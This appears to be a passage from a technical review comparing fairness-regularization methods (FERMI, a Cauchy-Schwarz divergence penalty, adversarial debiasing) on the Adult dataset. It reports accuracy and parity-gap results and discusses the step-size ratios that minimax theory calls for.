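Lowy and colleagues tested FERMI by training logistic regressions on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute and demographic parity as the goal. They varied the fairness weight to trace a curve of test error against unfairness, and compared it with curves for three earlier methods at batch sizes from 1 to 64. They also included a benchmark that changes each prediction to the more common label, "low income", with a fixed probability. This shrinks the gap between the sexes' rates of "high income" predictions in the same proportion as the gain in accuracy over always predicting "low income", so any useful method has to do better.

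FERMI had the best curve at every batch size, and with batches of 4 it almost matched its result with the full dataset. The three rival methods could not beat the simple benchmark at a batch size of 1, where a direct estimate of the dependence contains no information. The large-batch theorem requires thousands of records per step, far more than FERMI needed in these experiments.

In another run, they deleted the sex entry from 90% of the training records, leaving about 3,000 records with it. FERMI did only slightly worse than with complete data, while the other methods barely beat the benchmark.

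Lowy and colleagues compared their own method, FERMI, with three others, none of which was adversarial debiasing. When the label and the protected attribute each have two values, two of those methods are designed to minimise the same objective as FERMI. FERMI still beat both when it and they used the full dataset at every step. So the fairness of a trained classifier depends on how the objective is estimated and optimised as well as on the objective itself.

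A more recent comparison does include adversarial debiasing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalise the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between the two groups' score distributions. For densities q₀ and q₁ it is

−log[(∫q₀q₁)²/(∫q₀² · ∫q₁²)],

which is zero only if the distributions are equal. Their program estimates it directly from the scores in each batch, so there is no second player to train.

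They trained networks with three hidden layers on ten random splits of Adult, using batches of 1,024. The table gives means and standard deviations, with gaps in points.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fairness penalty | 85.6 ± 0.3% | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| penalty on the difference in average scores | 82.4 ± 0.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
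| penalty on mutual information | 81.8 ± 0.5% | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 2.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5% | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

Adversarial debiasing lost 4 points of accuracy and, on average, did not change the demographic parity gap. This is a poor result by the benchmark of Lowy and colleagues. About 75% of the people in this version of Adult have a low income. Replacing enough of the untreated network's predictions with "low income" to lower its accuracy to 81.6% would have reduced the gap to about 10 points.

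In the mutual information row, penalising this quantity directly almost closed the gap, at about the same accuracy. The best log-loss adversary on the output measures exactly this quantity, and the best one on a hidden layer measures something at least as large. The problem was therefore probably in training the adversary rather than in the game's objective.

Neural second players do not always fail. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty on the Rényi correlation, estimated with a neural network. It left a gap of 3.8 points at 80.1% accuracy.

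Liu and colleagues were testing their own regulariser, and their appendix on the adversarial result does not describe how they chose the adversary, its step size or its weight. These choices matter a great deal. In the 2018 experiment on Adult, with a growing α and a shrinking η_w, adversarial debiasing reduced both equalized odds gaps to about 1 point or less. The large standard deviation of 7.5 points fits the many warnings about unstable training.

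### Nobody has measured the quantity in the theorems

None of these experiments reports the norm of ∇Φ. They measure accuracy, gaps and leakage, and Kliachkin and colleagues also plot the loss and the constraint values over time. The closest thing to a test of the theory is Elazar and Goldberg's attacker, which approximates the best reply u*(w) and so shows how far the adversary lagged behind it.

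None of the experiments tests the predicted step-size ratio. The theorem for SGDA requires a ratio ρ of at least 16κ², which is never below 16. Celis and Keswani used a step size of 0.1 for both players, so ρ was 1. Han and colleagues trained the adversary with a tenth of the classifier's step size, although the theory calls for the adversary to have the larger one. For SSL-ALM, Kliachkin and colleagues tried several settings on validation data and chose a ratio of 5 in the Oklahoma experiment and 1 in the Virginia experiment. These choices don't contradict the theory, because its ratio is sufficient for every game with a given κ, and a smaller one may be enough in a particular game. Some of the experiments also use Adam or a second player whose problem is not strongly concave, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the experiments don't show whether a larger ratio would have reduced the leakage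 or the variation between runs.

FERMI would make both measurements easy. The second player's best reply has an exact formula, so one pass over the data gives ∇Φ(w) at any point in training. A developer could train the same logistic regression on Adult with ratios of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and record ∇Φ and the approval gap together.
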